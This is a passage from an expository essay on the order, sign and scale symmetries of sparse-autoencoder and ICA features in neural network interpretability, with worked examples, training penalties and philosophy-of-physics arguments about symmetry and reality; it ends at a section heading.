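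A member of the residual group is therefore one choice for the whole dataset, whereas a gauge transformation of the electromagnetic potential is specified by a function λ with a value at every point of spacetime. Gauge freedom raises a problem about determinism because two physicists who agree on the potential at every moment before noon may still disagree about it in the afternoon. This problem does not arise for features. If two researchers agree on every coefficient of a feature for the first thousand inputs, and the feature is active on at least one of them, then they have the same sign and scale for it and will agree on every later input.

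Changes to the order and sign of features are also discrete. A scale can change gradually, for example from 5 to 5.1, but two features are either exchanged or not. Small rescalings cannot reverse a direction either, because the scale would have to pass through zero, where the feature would vanish. By contrast, every gauge transformation of the form A_μ → A_μ + ∂_μλ can be built up gradually from no change by multiplying λ by a number that rises from 0 to 1. Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries with conserved quantities, relies on such small steps. It applies to continuous families of transformations and gives no conserved quantity for an exchange or reversal.

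In electromagnetism, the closest counterparts to a feature's sign and scale are the choice of which kind of electric charge to call positive and the choice of whether to state potentials in volts or millivolts. These conventions are older and simpler than the choice of λ. Physicists make each choice once, and it then holds at every place and time.

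## Which properties of a feature are invariant

Whether an electron's charge is negative depends on which kind of charge we call positive, but two electrons repel each other under either convention. To sort statements about features in the same way, we need quantities that stay the same when we reorder features, flip their signs or rescale them. We need enough of these quantities to answer every question that does not depend on convention.

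### Contributions as a complete set of invariants

The equation x = Da describes a single input. To describe all the inputs together, let X be the matrix whose columns are their activation vectors, and let aᵢᵀ be the row of feature i's coefficients on every input in turn. Multiplying the column dᵢ by the row aᵢᵀ gives a matrix whose columns are the feature's contributions, one for each input, and

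X = d₁a₁ᵀ + d₂a₂ᵀ + … + dₙaₙᵀ.

Each non-zero term is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The earlier example had two features and three inputs, so X is the sum of two such terms. The table lists their columns for each input.

| Input | Activation vector | Contribution of the feature along (3,4) | Contribution of the feature along (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
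| A | (6,8) | (6,8) | (0,0) |
| B | (5,0) | (0,0) | (5,0) |
| C | (2,4) | (3,4) | (−1,0) |

Rescaling a feature replaces dᵢ by sdᵢ and aᵢᵀ by aᵢᵀ/s, where s is any positive or negative number. The two factors cancel, so the term dᵢaᵢᵀ does not change. Reordering the features changes only the order of the terms in the sum. The unordered collection of terms is therefore invariant under the whole residual group.

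The collection of terms daᵀ, where d is a feature's direction and a lists its coefficients across inputs, is also a complete set of invariants. If two descriptions have the same collection, they differ at most by order, sign and scale. Matching equal terms accounts for the order, and each matched pair satisfies daᵀ = d′a′ᵀ. The feature is active on some input, where its coefficients are p in one description and p′ in the other. The columns for that input must agree, so pd = p′d′. Since pd is not zero, neither is p′, and d′ = sd with s = p/p′. Substituting this gives daᵀ = sda′ᵀ, and because d has at least one non-zero entry, a′ᵀ = aᵀ/s. The two descriptions of the feature therefore differ only by a rescaling. In the example, input A gives 2 × (3,4) = 10 × (0.6,0.8), so s is 1/5, and the coefficients 2, 0 and 1 become 10, 0 and 5.

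*Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval, 2021) builds on this fact to study how to split a matrix into a product of two sparse ones. It proves that, apart from degenerate cases, the factors are unique up to order and scale exactly when the rank-one terms are unique up to order. The identification theorems for features can be stated in the same way. When the conditions of Comon's theorem or of Hillar and Sommer's hold, only one collection of terms fits both the data and the assumptions.

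The degenerate cases involve terms that are zero. If a feature is inactive on every input, its term is the zero matrix whatever direction the dictionary gives it, so the data do not constrain that direction. Trained autoencoders contain such "dead" features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, count a feature as dead if it has not been active in ten million samples, and report that under one per cent of features are dead.

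The matrix X on its own is invariant but not complete, because different sets of terms can give the same X. For example, we get the same X if we take (1,0) and (0,1) as the directions and the entries of each activation vector as the coefficients. Similarly, the field strength outside the Aharonov–Bohm coil is the same for potentials that belong to different orbits.

### Properties one by one

We can use completeness to test whether any other property is invariant. Descriptions with the same contributions lie in the same orbit, so an invariant property can depend only on the contributions. Conversely, any property we can calculate from the contributions without using their order is invariant.

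Some properties in the next table need definitions. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of numbers is, and is positive when the long tail is on the high side. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. Ablating a feature means setting its coefficient to zero, and steering with it means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation vector to change what the network does. The gradient lists how fast an output of the network, such as its score for a particular next word, changes with each entry of x. Suppose the gradient on input C is (1,2).

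| Property | With (3,4) and (1,0) | With (−1,0) and (0.6,0.8) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the feature along (3,4) in the list | 1 | 2 | changes |
| Length of its direction | 5 | 1 | changes |
| Its coefficient on A | 2 | 10 | changes |
| Vector added by steering with one unit of it | (3,4) | (0.6,0.8) | changes |
| Sum of absolute coefficients on C | 2 | 6 | changes |
| Skewness of the feature along (1,0) | 0.63 | −0.63 | depends on sign |
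| Cosine between the two directions | 0.6 | −0.6 | depends on sign |
| Input with the highest coefficient of the feature along (1,0) | B | C | depends on sign |
| Line through the direction (3,4) | same line | same line | invariant |
| Contribution of the feature along (3,4) on A | (6,8) | (6,8) | invariant |
| Ratio of its coefficients on A and C | 2 : 1 | 10 : 5 | invariant |
| Inputs where its coefficient is zero | B | B | invariant |
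| Number of active features on C | 2 | 2 | invariant |
| Kurtosis of the feature along (1,0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | invariant |
| Activation vector of C after ablating the feature along (3,4) | (−1,0) | (−1,0) | invariant |
| Gradient times coefficient for that feature on C | 11 | 11 | invariant |
| Sum on C of absolute coefficients, each times the length of its direction | 6 | 6 | invariant |

Ablation is invariant because it subtracts a feature's contribution. The rate at which the output changes with a coefficient is the dot product of the gradient and the direction. With the gradient (1,2), this rate is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 for the direction (3,4) and 2.2 for (0.6,0.8), so it depends on the direction's scale. Multiplying the rate by the corresponding coefficient, 1 or 5, gives 11 both times, because the product equals the dot product of the gradient and the contribution. The feature along (1,0)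 gets −1 in both descriptions. The two products add up to 10, the dot product of the gradient and the activation vector (2,4), so they divide an invariant total between the features.

Steering is different because the effect of adding "one unit" of a feature depends on the description. Adding one unit of the feature along (3,4) to input C gives (5,8) in one description and (2.6,4.8) in the other. For the feature along (1,0), the two descriptions push the activation vector in opposite directions. So if an experimenter reports steering "with strength 10", we can't tell how large the intervention was or which way it pushed unless we also know the length and sign of the direction.

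One remedy is to state the dose as a multiple of the feature's own contribution. Doubling the feature along (3,4) on input C adds (3,4) to the activation vector in every description. Anthropic did this with a small four-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models). The team multiplied each feature's coefficient by zero or by two on inputs where it was active, and measured how much worse the network's predictions became. For comparison, they also changed the activation vectors in other ways, by the same amount as setting the coefficient to zero had changed them. The features influenced the predictions more than the comparisons would suggest, although the team called the result preliminary. The multipliers and the sizes of the changes are invariant, so the result does not depend on the units of the features.

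Multiplying a feature's coefficients by a negative number reverses the sign of their skewness but leaves their kurtosis unchanged. Skewness is the average cube of the coefficients' deviations from their mean, divided by the cube of their standard deviation. Multiplying the coefficients by s multiplies the first quantity by s³ and the second by |s|³, so skewness changes sign when s is negative. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so the sign cancels. The kurtosis of 1.5 is uninformative here, because any three numbers that are not all equal have that kurtosis. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, a 2023 study of how language models represent words, flips axes where necessary to make every skewness positive. This rule cannot determine a sign for the feature along (3,4), because its coefficients 2, 0 and 1 are symmetric about their mean and so have zero skewness.

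The row on the highest coefficient matters because researchers commonly interpret a feature by reading the inputs on which its coefficient is highest. For the feature along (1,0), if two researchers chose opposite signs, one would read B and the other C. Sparse autoencoders that allow no negative coefficients avoid this problem because they leave no choice of sign, so the three rows marked "depends on sign" become invariant. The problem returns with AbsTopK, a variant that Nelson and colleagues adopt, which keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative. With AbsTopK, a researcher should read both the inputs with the most positive coefficients and those with the most negative.

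### Comparing inputs by their coefficients

The similarity of two inputs, measured by the cosine of the angle between their lists of coefficients, depends on the description. Inputs A and C have the lists (2,0) and (1,−1) in one description, with a cosine of 0.71, and (0,10) and (1,5) in the other, with a cosine of 0.98. Neither cosine is more correct, since the coefficients of different features can have different units.

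This is a known problem in recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from the product of two learned matrices, one with a row for each user and the other with a row for each item. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some of these models one can rescale each learned dimension without changing any prediction, which makes the cosine between two items arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls this a gauge freedom and accepts the algebra, but blames training objectives that do not fix the scales. It argues that constraining every learned vector to length one during training removes the freedom. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends using invariant quantities instead. For features, one such quantity is the cosine between the activation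 vectors, which is 0.98 for A and C. It is invariant under the residual group, but not under every linear map of the activation space.

Both papers use "gauge" in the broad sense. Like the rescalings in the residual group, the ones they discuss apply to a whole learned dimension at once.

### The zero point

The residual group multiplies coefficients but never adds anything to them. The algebra would permit additions too. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder adds a constant vector b, so that x = Da + b. We can therefore add a number c to one feature's coefficient on every input, provided that we also subtract c times its direction from b. In the example b is zero. Adding 1 to the coefficients of the feature along (3,4) changes them from 2, 0 and 1 to 3, 1 and 2, and changes b to (−3,−4). Input B now has

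1 × (3,4) + 5 × (1,0) − (3,4) = (5,0),

as before, and A and C also keep their activation vectors.

Sparsity rules out this shift, because the feature was zero on B and is now active on all three inputs. In the large dictionary that Wang and colleagues trained on Gemma, the average feature is active on about 2 per cent of tokens. After a shift by c, it would be zero only on tokens where its old coefficient was −c, and so active on nearly all tokens. Sparsity therefore sets the coefficient's zero at the value it has on about 98 per cent of tokens.

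In independent component analysis (ICA), by contrast, only the convention of subtracting the mean fixes where a coefficient is zero, because independent coefficients remain independent after a shift. A coefficient of zero then means that the component is at its average value on that input, not that it is absent. Without that convention, the line through the direction and the kurtosis are the only two of the nine rows marked "invariant" in the table that remain invariant. The other seven depend on a feature's contribution or on where its coefficient is zero, and a shift can change both. The example's coefficients went into ICA without a constant vector, so their zero point was taken as given.

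Even a sparse autoencoder can measure a feature's strength from the wrong zero point. The standard encoder uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the threshold then determines both whether a feature counts as active and the point from which the encoder measures its strength. Suppose a feature has strengths 2 and 1 on two inputs, and the encoder needs a threshold of 0.5 to screen out noise. It then outputs 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and no rescaling can correct this. Newer designs, including gated autoencoders, separate detecting a feature from measuring its strength. The ratio of two coefficients is invariant in either kind of design, but it can still be inaccurate.

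### Scales of measurement

Psychologists met a similar question. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. Its final report used a scale of loudness as the example, and its 19 members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by the group of changes one can make to the numbers without spoiling their use.

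- On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts, and we may exchange them at will.
- On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any change that preserves the order is harmless.
- On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, we may multiply all values by a positive constant and add another constant.
- On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, we may only multiply by a positive constant, because the zero is not a matter of choice.

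Stevens used invariance under the group to decide which statistics suit a scale. Similarly, a sentence about measurements is meaningful if no permitted change of numbers can turn it from true to false. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test for temperatures in Celsius, because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. "This plank is twice as long as that one" passes because, if true, it stays true in any unit of length.

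The position of a feature in the dictionary is on a nominal scale. Stevens allows only one statistic for numbers that name individuals, the number of cases, and the number of features is an invariant. The non-negative coefficients of a sparse autoencoder are on a ratio scale, with a separate unit for each feature. ICA coefficients are on a weaker scale because ICA permits a shift and both positive and negative multiples, whereas Narens (1981) defines ratio and interval scales by positive multiples only.

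These scales settle which sentences about a coefficient are meaningful:

- "The coefficient of 'muddy footprint' is 4 on this token" is incomplete, just as a length of 4 without a unit is.
- "'Muddy footprint' is twice as strong on this token as on that one" is meaningful for a sparse autoencoder, but not for ICA while the shift is open.
- "It is stronger here than there" is also meaningful for a sparse autoencoder without negative coefficients. If signs are free, a flip reverses it. What remains is betweenness: the feature along (1,0) has coefficients −1, 0 and 5, or 1, 0 and −5, and input A lies between the others both times.
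- "It is absent here" requires a real zero, so it is meaningful for sparse autoencoders only.
- "The step from B to C is as large as the step from C to A" is meaningful under all these conventions. For the feature along (3,4), both steps are 1 in one description and 5 in the other.

The standard deviation divided by the mean is suitable for a ratio scale but not for an interval scale, because multiplying every value by a positive constant leaves it unchanged, while adding a constant changes it. It is 0.82 for the coefficients 2, 0 and 1, and also for 10, 0 and 5, which are five times as large. Adding 1 to the original coefficients gives 3, 1 and 2, for which it is 0.41.

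"'Muddy footprint' is stronger than 'broken window' on this token" compares numbers in unrelated units, like asking whether someone's height exceeds their weight. On input C, the two features have coefficients of equal size in one description, 1 and −1, but coefficients of 5 and 1 in the other. A meaningful comparison would use the lengths of their contributions, which are 5 and 1 in both descriptions. For the same reason, it makes no sense to add up the coefficients of different features, yet the most common early method of training sparse autoencoders did so.

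### The sparsity penalty

Early sparse autoencoders were trained to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|),

where x̂ is the decoder's output, ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the second term. The sum of absolute coefficients, known as the L1 penalty, stands in for the number of active features. Counting them directly gives training nothing to follow, because the count does not change when a coefficient changes slightly.

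*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the flaw. If training makes the directions longer and the encoder's parameters correspondingly smaller, the coefficients shrink, while the output and the number of active features stay the same. With the directions (3,4) and (1,0), the penalty on input C is 2. With (30,40) and (10,0), the coefficients are 0.1 and −0.1, so the penalty falls to 0.2. Training can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without switching off any features, which removes the pressure towards sparsity. Anthropic prevented this in its first large study of sparse autoencoders, in 2023, by holding every direction at length one, and others did the same.

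In April 2024 Anthropic replaced the penalty with

λ(|a₁|‖d₁‖ + |a₂|‖d₂‖ + … + |aₙ|‖dₙ‖).

Each product is the length of a contribution, so the sum is invariant. The last row of the table shows this sum, which is 6 on input C in both descriptions. Lengthening a direction no longer lowers the penalty, so the directions can have any length during training. Afterwards the team rescaled them to length one for convenience, which did not change any predictions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

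Anthropic believed that the new loss was its most important improvement since the 2023 study. That is surprising, because for any dictionary the new loss equals the old loss of the same dictionary with its directions rescaled to length one. The lowest loss that either method could reach is therefore the same. The choice of convention may still affect which dictionary training finds, and the benefit must come from that or from other changes that the team made at the same time and had not tested separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer some independent support for the first explanation, since they no longer had to restart dead features periodically after switching their gated autoencoders to the invariant penalty.

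The invariant penalty kept one fault of the old one. It penalizes a feature's strength as well as its presence. Suppose a single feature is active, with a contribution of length L, and the autoencoder gives it length ℓ. The loss is (L − ℓ)² + λℓ, which is lowest at ℓ = L − λ/2. With λ = 1, contributions of lengths 10 and 5 become 9.5 and 4.5, and their ratio rises from 2 to about 2.1. Researchers call this reduction in length shrinkage. It changes the contributions themselves, so no choice of units can undo it.

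The effect of a given λ still depends on the scale of the activation vectors. Multiplying them all by ten would increase the squared error a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold. Anthropic therefore multiplies each dataset by a constant that makes the average length of its vectors equal to the square root of their number of entries, so that a given λ means the same thing for networks of different sizes.

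Most recent designs avoid shrinkage by penalising or limiting the number of active features, a number that is invariant. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU autoencoder sets a coefficient to zero if it is below a threshold, leaves it unchanged otherwise, and penalises the number of active features. The researchers smooth the jump slightly during training so that the threshold can be learned. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activation vectors at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity. Its drawback, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), is that one cannot choose the number of active features in advance and has to find the right penalty weight λ by laborious trial and error.

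Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty that applies tanh to four times the length of each contribution. Tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at one, so each strong contribution adds about the same amount. For input C, with lengths 5 and 1, the penalty before multiplication by λ is 2.00, equal to the number of active features. The formula includes the length of the direction because the penalty would otherwise be only 0.76 for the raw coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1 from the lengthened dictionary.

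Researchers now use the older L1 penalty mainly for comparison. In June 2024 Anthropic confirmed that gated and TopK autoencoders clearly outperformed autoencoders trained with it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, still includes an L1 autoencoder among its standard designs and trains it with a 2024 Anthropic recipe. Nelson and colleagues describe TopK as the most popular choice today.

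TopK has no penalty that rescaling could lower, but its output still depends on the units of the coefficients, because it compares the coefficients of different features to decide which ones to keep. Suppose we apply AbsTopK with k = 1 to input C, the vector (2,4). With the directions (3,4) and (0.1,0), the coefficients are 1 and −10, so the rule keeps the second feature and the output is (−1,0). With the directions (0.6,0.8) and (1,0), the coefficients are 5 and −1, so it keeps the first feature and the output is (3,4), which is much closer to the input. Rescaling the coefficients is therefore harmless only after the selection. If every direction has length one, the absolute value of each coefficient is the length of its contribution, and the rule keeps the k longest contributions, whatever units we later use to report them.

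## Does variation under a symmetry show that a quantity is unreal?

On input A, the feature along (3,4) has the coefficient 2 in one description and 10 in another, but its contribution is (6,8) in both. Inferring from this that the contribution is real and the coefficient is not requires further premises, and the inference gives the wrong answer for some of the problems that ICA was designed to solve. Philosophers of physics often reason in this way about potentials and other quantities.

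### The argument in premises

The philosophers Jenann Ismael and Bas van Fraassen argued in 2003 that symmetries can guide us to the superfluous parts of a theory. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, set out how such an inference could be justified. Applied to descriptions in general, the argument runs as follows:

1. A symmetry turns every adequate description into another that is equally adequate.
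2. Nobody can therefore detect a quantity that varies under the symmetry.
3. We should not count a quantity as real if nobody can detect it and we can do without it.

Dasgupta's main example is absolute velocity. Newton believed that every body has a definite velocity relative to absolute space. But his laws of motion and gravity involve only masses, distances and accelerations. If everything in the universe moved five miles per hour faster towards the north, these would stay the same and the laws would still hold. Absolute velocity therefore varies under a symmetry of the laws.

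Absolute velocity is also undetectable. Suppose someone has built a device to find out whether a body is at absolute rest, and its screen shows "at rest" when we place a resting body in front of it. Now imagine a universe that differs from ours only in that everything has an extra velocity of five miles per hour in the same direction. The body is moving in that universe, but the particles of the screen have the same relative positions, so the screen still shows "at rest". Since the laws hold in that universe too, the device would behave this way under them if the body were moving. The device therefore cannot distinguish rest from motion, however it works.

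Dasgupta uses "undetectable" in a strong sense. A quantity is undetectable if it is physically impossible for it to affect our senses, even through instruments. Electrons are detectable because a particle accelerator can turn their presence into the movement of a dial.

The third premise is a version of Ockham's razor, and it applies only when an equally good theory without the quantity is available. Newton knew that absolute velocity was undetectable, but Dasgupta thinks he was right to believe in it. Newton's experiment with a spinning bucket of water gave him good reason to think that a theory of motion needed more than the motion of bodies relative to one another, and he knew of no other theory without absolute velocity. Galilean spacetime, a later framework that defines absolute acceleration but not absolute velocity, removed this reason to believe in absolute velocity.

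An argument against absolute velocity that leaves out detection can't simply say that absolute velocity makes no difference to anything, because a body's absolute velocity now affects its absolute velocity later. *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference* (2022) replies that quantities that vary under a symmetry have no effect on how the invariant quantities evolve, and that a theory should not contain such idle quantities. A believer in absolute velocity can ask why only effects on invariant quantities should count. The obvious answer is that those are the ones we can observe, which brings detection back into the argument.

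### What makes a description adequate

Dasgupta shows that satisfying a theory's equations is too weak a test of whether a description is adequate, because any transformation that turns solutions into solutions would then count as a symmetry. Suppose one solution has a single particle at rest and another has ten moving particles. A transformation that swaps these two and leaves every other solution alone turns solutions into solutions, so it would count as a symmetry, and we would have to conclude that nobody can detect whether the universe contains one particle or ten.

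The philosopher Gordon Belot raised a similar problem in 2013. He found two principles in the literature. The first is that symmetries are the transformations that turn solutions into solutions. The second is that two solutions represent the same physical situation if and only if a symmetry relates them. Together they imply that all solutions of a theory represent the same situation. Belot challenged his readers to find "a general and interesting formal notion of symmetry" that would make the second principle true.

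Dasgupta argues that no formal definition of symmetry is enough, because a symmetry must also preserve how things appear. It is hard to explain "appear" without assuming what is real. In the nineteenth century, people would have counted the distance between two objects among the things we observe. But the symmetries of special relativity change such distances, and physicists came to believe that distance depends on a frame of reference. They could not have drawn this conclusion if they had required symmetries, by definition, to preserve distance. Dasgupta therefore suggests that symmetries should preserve how things look, or which simple reports are correct. People can agree on a report such as "The trolley travelled two metres" whatever they think about the nature of space.

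In *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, Fletcher (2018) doubts that we can settle what is observable before we interpret any theory. Two states that look the same to us may differ slightly when measured with a finer instrument. If symmetries had to preserve everything that any possible instrument could reveal, there might be no symmetries. Fletcher proposes that we settle symmetries and observable quantities together. Researchers would start with a theory and a provisional list of what they can observe, work out which transformations preserve everything on the list, and revise the list as new experiments and arguments come in.

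Handedness is one of his examples. Before 1956, physicists commonly assumed that no experiment could reveal an absolute difference between left and right. That year, C. S. Wu and her colleagues found such a difference in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60, which showed that a supposed symmetry of nature did not hold.

Fletcher's notion of symmetry is not formal, so his proposal does not meet Belot's challenge. It shows that we can do without a formal notion, but then every conclusion that a quantity is unreal is provisional. The philosopher James Read leaves the definition of symmetry open and considers only the symmetries that preserve a theory's empirical content.

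The same question arises for features. If an adequate description only has to reproduce the activation vectors, the dictionary could be any invertible matrix, and almost everything about features would vary. Input A, for example, has one active feature if the directions are (3,4) and (1,0), and two if they are (1,0) and (0,1). If an adequate description must also have sparse or independent coefficients, only order, sign and scale can vary. So the argument counts against either the features themselves or only their order, sign and scale, depending on whether sparsity and independence are among the facts that a description has to capture. We can't use the symmetries to settle this, because we have to settle it before we know what the symmetries are.

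What we count as an observation of the network also matters. Many language models rescale the last activation vector to a standard size before they compute scores for the next word. Doubling that vector on every input would therefore leave the predictions unchanged, apart from tiny numerical effects. If we observed only the predictions, the vector's length would vary under a symmetry and look like surplus structure. But we can also read the activation vectors, so we would see the doubling. Below, we count both activations and weights as observable.

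### Two attitudes to symmetry

In *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, Møller-Nielsen (2016) distinguishes two views of what we may conclude once we have agreed on the symmetries. On the interpretational view, we may immediately treat models related by a symmetry as representing the same physical situation. On the motivational view, the symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a clear account of what the models have in common. Until we have one, we must take them to represent different situations that nobody can tell apart.

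Møller-Nielsen defends the motivational view with another symmetry of Newton's theory. Read literally, the theory allows a group of bodies to be at rest with no outside force on it, to move at a constant absolute velocity, or to accelerate together in a uniform gravitational field. No measurement can distinguish the three cases. Someone who takes the interpretational view may call them the same situation, but must then say what that situation is. Newton's theory explains relative velocity and acceleration in terms of absolute velocity, so we cannot simply remove absolute velocity from it.

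Someone who accepts undetectable facts can at least explain why they are hidden, since we can observe only the relative positions and motions of bodies. Møller-Nielsen thinks such facts are undesirable but not absurd, and he sees no guarantee that we can always find a theory without them. Here Newton–Cartan theory avoids them. It builds gravity into the geometry of spacetime and has essentially one model for all three cases.

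Electromagnetism provides an example of a good account of common content. Møller-Nielsen takes the field strength to be what gauge-related potentials have in common, although he notes that the Aharonov–Bohm effect raises doubts about this.

Jacobs (2022), in *Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity*, finds the demand for a clear account ambiguous. It could be met by a statement of what exists, such as "only the distances between particles are real", even if the equations still refer to absolute positions, or it could require a formalism whose parts directly represent what exists. Jacobs argues for the second, stricter demand. We could define a theory's content as whatever all the equivalent descriptions share, and then check whether any proposed quantity belongs to it. But he compares this to a freedom-of-information request, where we have to know the right question before we can get the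 answer. It would also reverse the order of explanation, since descriptions are equivalent because of what they represent. According to Jacobs, Read no longer thinks that a new formalism is always necessary.

Redescribed features meet even the stricter demand, because the rank-one terms state what the descriptions have in common. Someone who takes the motivational view can therefore treat the descriptions as equivalent, but only if they don't disagree about any further fact. Two descriptions can have this much in common and still differ in other ways, as with the recordings for which ICA was developed.

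### Voices and brain signals

Suppose several people, including Anna, are talking in a room with two microphones 2.5 metres apart. Anna stands one metre from the first microphone and two metres from the second. Sound pressure halves when the distance doubles, if we ignore echoes. If she had stood two and four metres away and spoken with twice the sound pressure, each microphone would have received the same signal from her, apart from short delays that the equation x = Da leaves out. Her direction would be (1, 0.5) in the first case and (0.5, 0.25) in the second, and her coefficients would be twice as large in the second. The two cases differ by a rescaling, so ICA cannot distinguish them.

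The rescaling turns one adequate description of the recordings into another, so no analysis of the recordings can reveal how loudly Anna spoke. We can also do without her loudness, because her contribution to each microphone accounts for everything she added to the recordings. By the argument from symmetry, it would follow that she did not really speak at any particular loudness.

That is absurd, and the mistake is the step to undetectability. Nobody can detect Anna's loudness from these recordings, but anyone could have measured it with a microphone near her lips, or worked it out later from a note of where she stood. The rescaling preserves the recordings but not everything that people in the room could have observed, so it is a symmetry of the data but not a symmetry in Dasgupta's sense. The ambiguity is ordinary ignorance that more information would remove.

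The sign of a source in electroencephalography (EEG) is a similar case. Electrodes on the scalp record voltages from currents in the brain, and researchers use independent component analysis (ICA) to separate the recording into sources. Each source has a pattern of weights across the electrodes and a time course. Reversing the signs of both leaves the recording unchanged, so ICA cannot determine the polarity of the time course. But the current in a patch of cortex has a real direction at any given moment. The source's contribution to the recording, which is the product of its weights and time course, is invariant and shows which electrodes the source made more positive at that moment. To infer the direction and strength of the current, researchers also need to know where the source is and how the head conducts electricity.

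Song and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data. The program that generates such data multiplies particular coefficients by particular directions, so its memory contains one true length and sign for each direction. An autoencoder trained only on the resulting vectors cannot recover these lengths and signs.

### Is there a further fact about a feature?

Microphones capture only part of what happens in a room, but researchers can read every activation and weight in a network and run it again on any input. If a feature's coefficient had a true value beyond its contributions, that value should show up somewhere in these numbers.

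A feature's coefficient is a number that the autoencoder or ICA program computes after the network has produced the activation vector x. Later layers receive x, not a separate list of coefficients and directions, so a feature affects them only through its contributions, each a coefficient times a direction. The network doesn't usually compute the coefficient in producing x either, because it adds up the outputs of many units and a typical feature direction is spread over many of them.

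A feature that coincides with the output of a single neuron is an exception. The neuron computes a number, and the network multiplies it by a fixed list of weights before adding the result to x. The network therefore does store a coefficient and a direction that we can look up, and these are the nearest counterpart to Anna's loudness. But if the neuron uses the ReLU function, we could double its incoming weights (and the constant added to its input) and halve its outgoing weights. The stored coefficient would double and x would stay the same on every input. So we can detect the stored coefficient, and it depends on how this network computes the feature, but it makes no difference to what the feature does.

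The outside world does not supply a true scale either. Suppose a feature's contributions grew in proportion to the temperatures mentioned in a text. It would be convenient to state its coefficients in degrees, but we would have to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Passive symmetries

Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *The passive symmetries of machine learning*, call the symmetries that arise from ambiguities of this kind passive. Any representation of data involves arbitrary choices by the investigator. Because these choices lie outside the process that generated the data, each gives rise to an exact symmetry. Their examples include coordinate freedom, gauge symmetry and the choice of units.

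Physicists contrast passive transformations, which redescribe a system, with active ones, which turn it into a different possible system. Dasgupta's boost of the universe is active, because it makes everything move faster. The same formula can describe either kind. Rescaling Anna's voice could be a change of units, from pascals to millipascals of sound pressure, or a change from a quiet speaker nearby to a loud one farther away. The change of speaker is active, and we cannot tell from ICA which situation was real. Rescaling a feature that does not coincide with a neuron can only be a change of units, because both descriptions are of a network with the same activations and weights.

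The order of features is passive, and so is the order of voices, since no voice in a room is inherently the first. ICA does not identify which of its outputs is Anna's voice, but we can find out by listening, whatever number the output has. Researchers sometimes sort features by a measure of importance, such as the average length of their contributions. This order is informative, but all of its information comes from the contributions.

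Flipping a feature's sign is a passive change where its coefficients can be positive or negative. An active change would reverse the feature's contribution inside the network. On input C, the feature along (1,0) contributes (−1,0) to the activation vector (2,4). Reversing this gives (4,4), and with the gradient (1,2) the output would rise by about 2. An active reversal therefore changes the network's output, much as cobalt-60 behaves differently from its mirror image. No experiment on a network could show that we had chosen the wrong direction as positive, just as Wu's experiment on cobalt-60 could not show that we had swapped the words "left" and "right".

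Changes of scale are also passive, with the single-neuron case as a partial exception. The active counterpart, doubling a feature's contributions, changes x and usually the predictions, and we can test this by running the network. The corresponding question in physics is harder to settle. Dasgupta asks whether multiplying every mass in the universe by the same factor, perhaps with a matching change in the strength of gravity, would leave everything looking the same. He is unsure, because nobody has experienced such a change, and he suspects that the answer may depend on the philosophy of mind.

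None of this makes a feature's strength unreal. A plank has the same length whether we describe it as 2 metres or 200 centimetres long. Similarly, a passive rescaling changes only a number, which is not by itself a candidate for reality. Jacobs reports a related point by the philosopher Hartry Field about the gravitational constant, whose numerical value depends on the units chosen. Field wanted explanations in physics that do without such arbitrary numbers. The length of a feature's contribution meets that standard.

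### Undetected features

Researchers with full access to a network can still be ignorant about its features. Suppose the network has a feature for a rare script, and no text in their collection contains this script. A description of their data could then give the feature any direction, as it could for a dead feature. The direction varies under a transformation that preserves everything they have recorded, but it is not their arbitrary choice, because they would find it if they fed the network text in that script.

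Dasgupta discusses a similar case that David Baker suggested to him. Imagine two kinds of particle, Aons and Bons, that behave differently only under certain conditions. If we swapped all the Aons and Bons that never meet these conditions, the laws would still hold and everything would look the same. But we should not conclude that these Aons and Bons do not differ, because the difference is undetectable only in particles we selected because they never meet the conditions. Dasgupta therefore applies Ockham's razor only to undetectable properties that we cannot define in terms of detectable ones. An Aon that never meets the conditions is still an Aon, and being an Aon is detectable in other particles. By the same standard, the direction of the rare-script feature is real but unknown.

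## Ways to remove surplus structure: conventions, reduction and sophistication

Every stored dictionary lists its features in some order, with some signs and scale, so we have to deal with these choices even if they belong only to the description. Philosophers of physics have compared the options on a much simpler case. Dewar (2019), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, imagines a world containing only gloves.

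### A world of gloves

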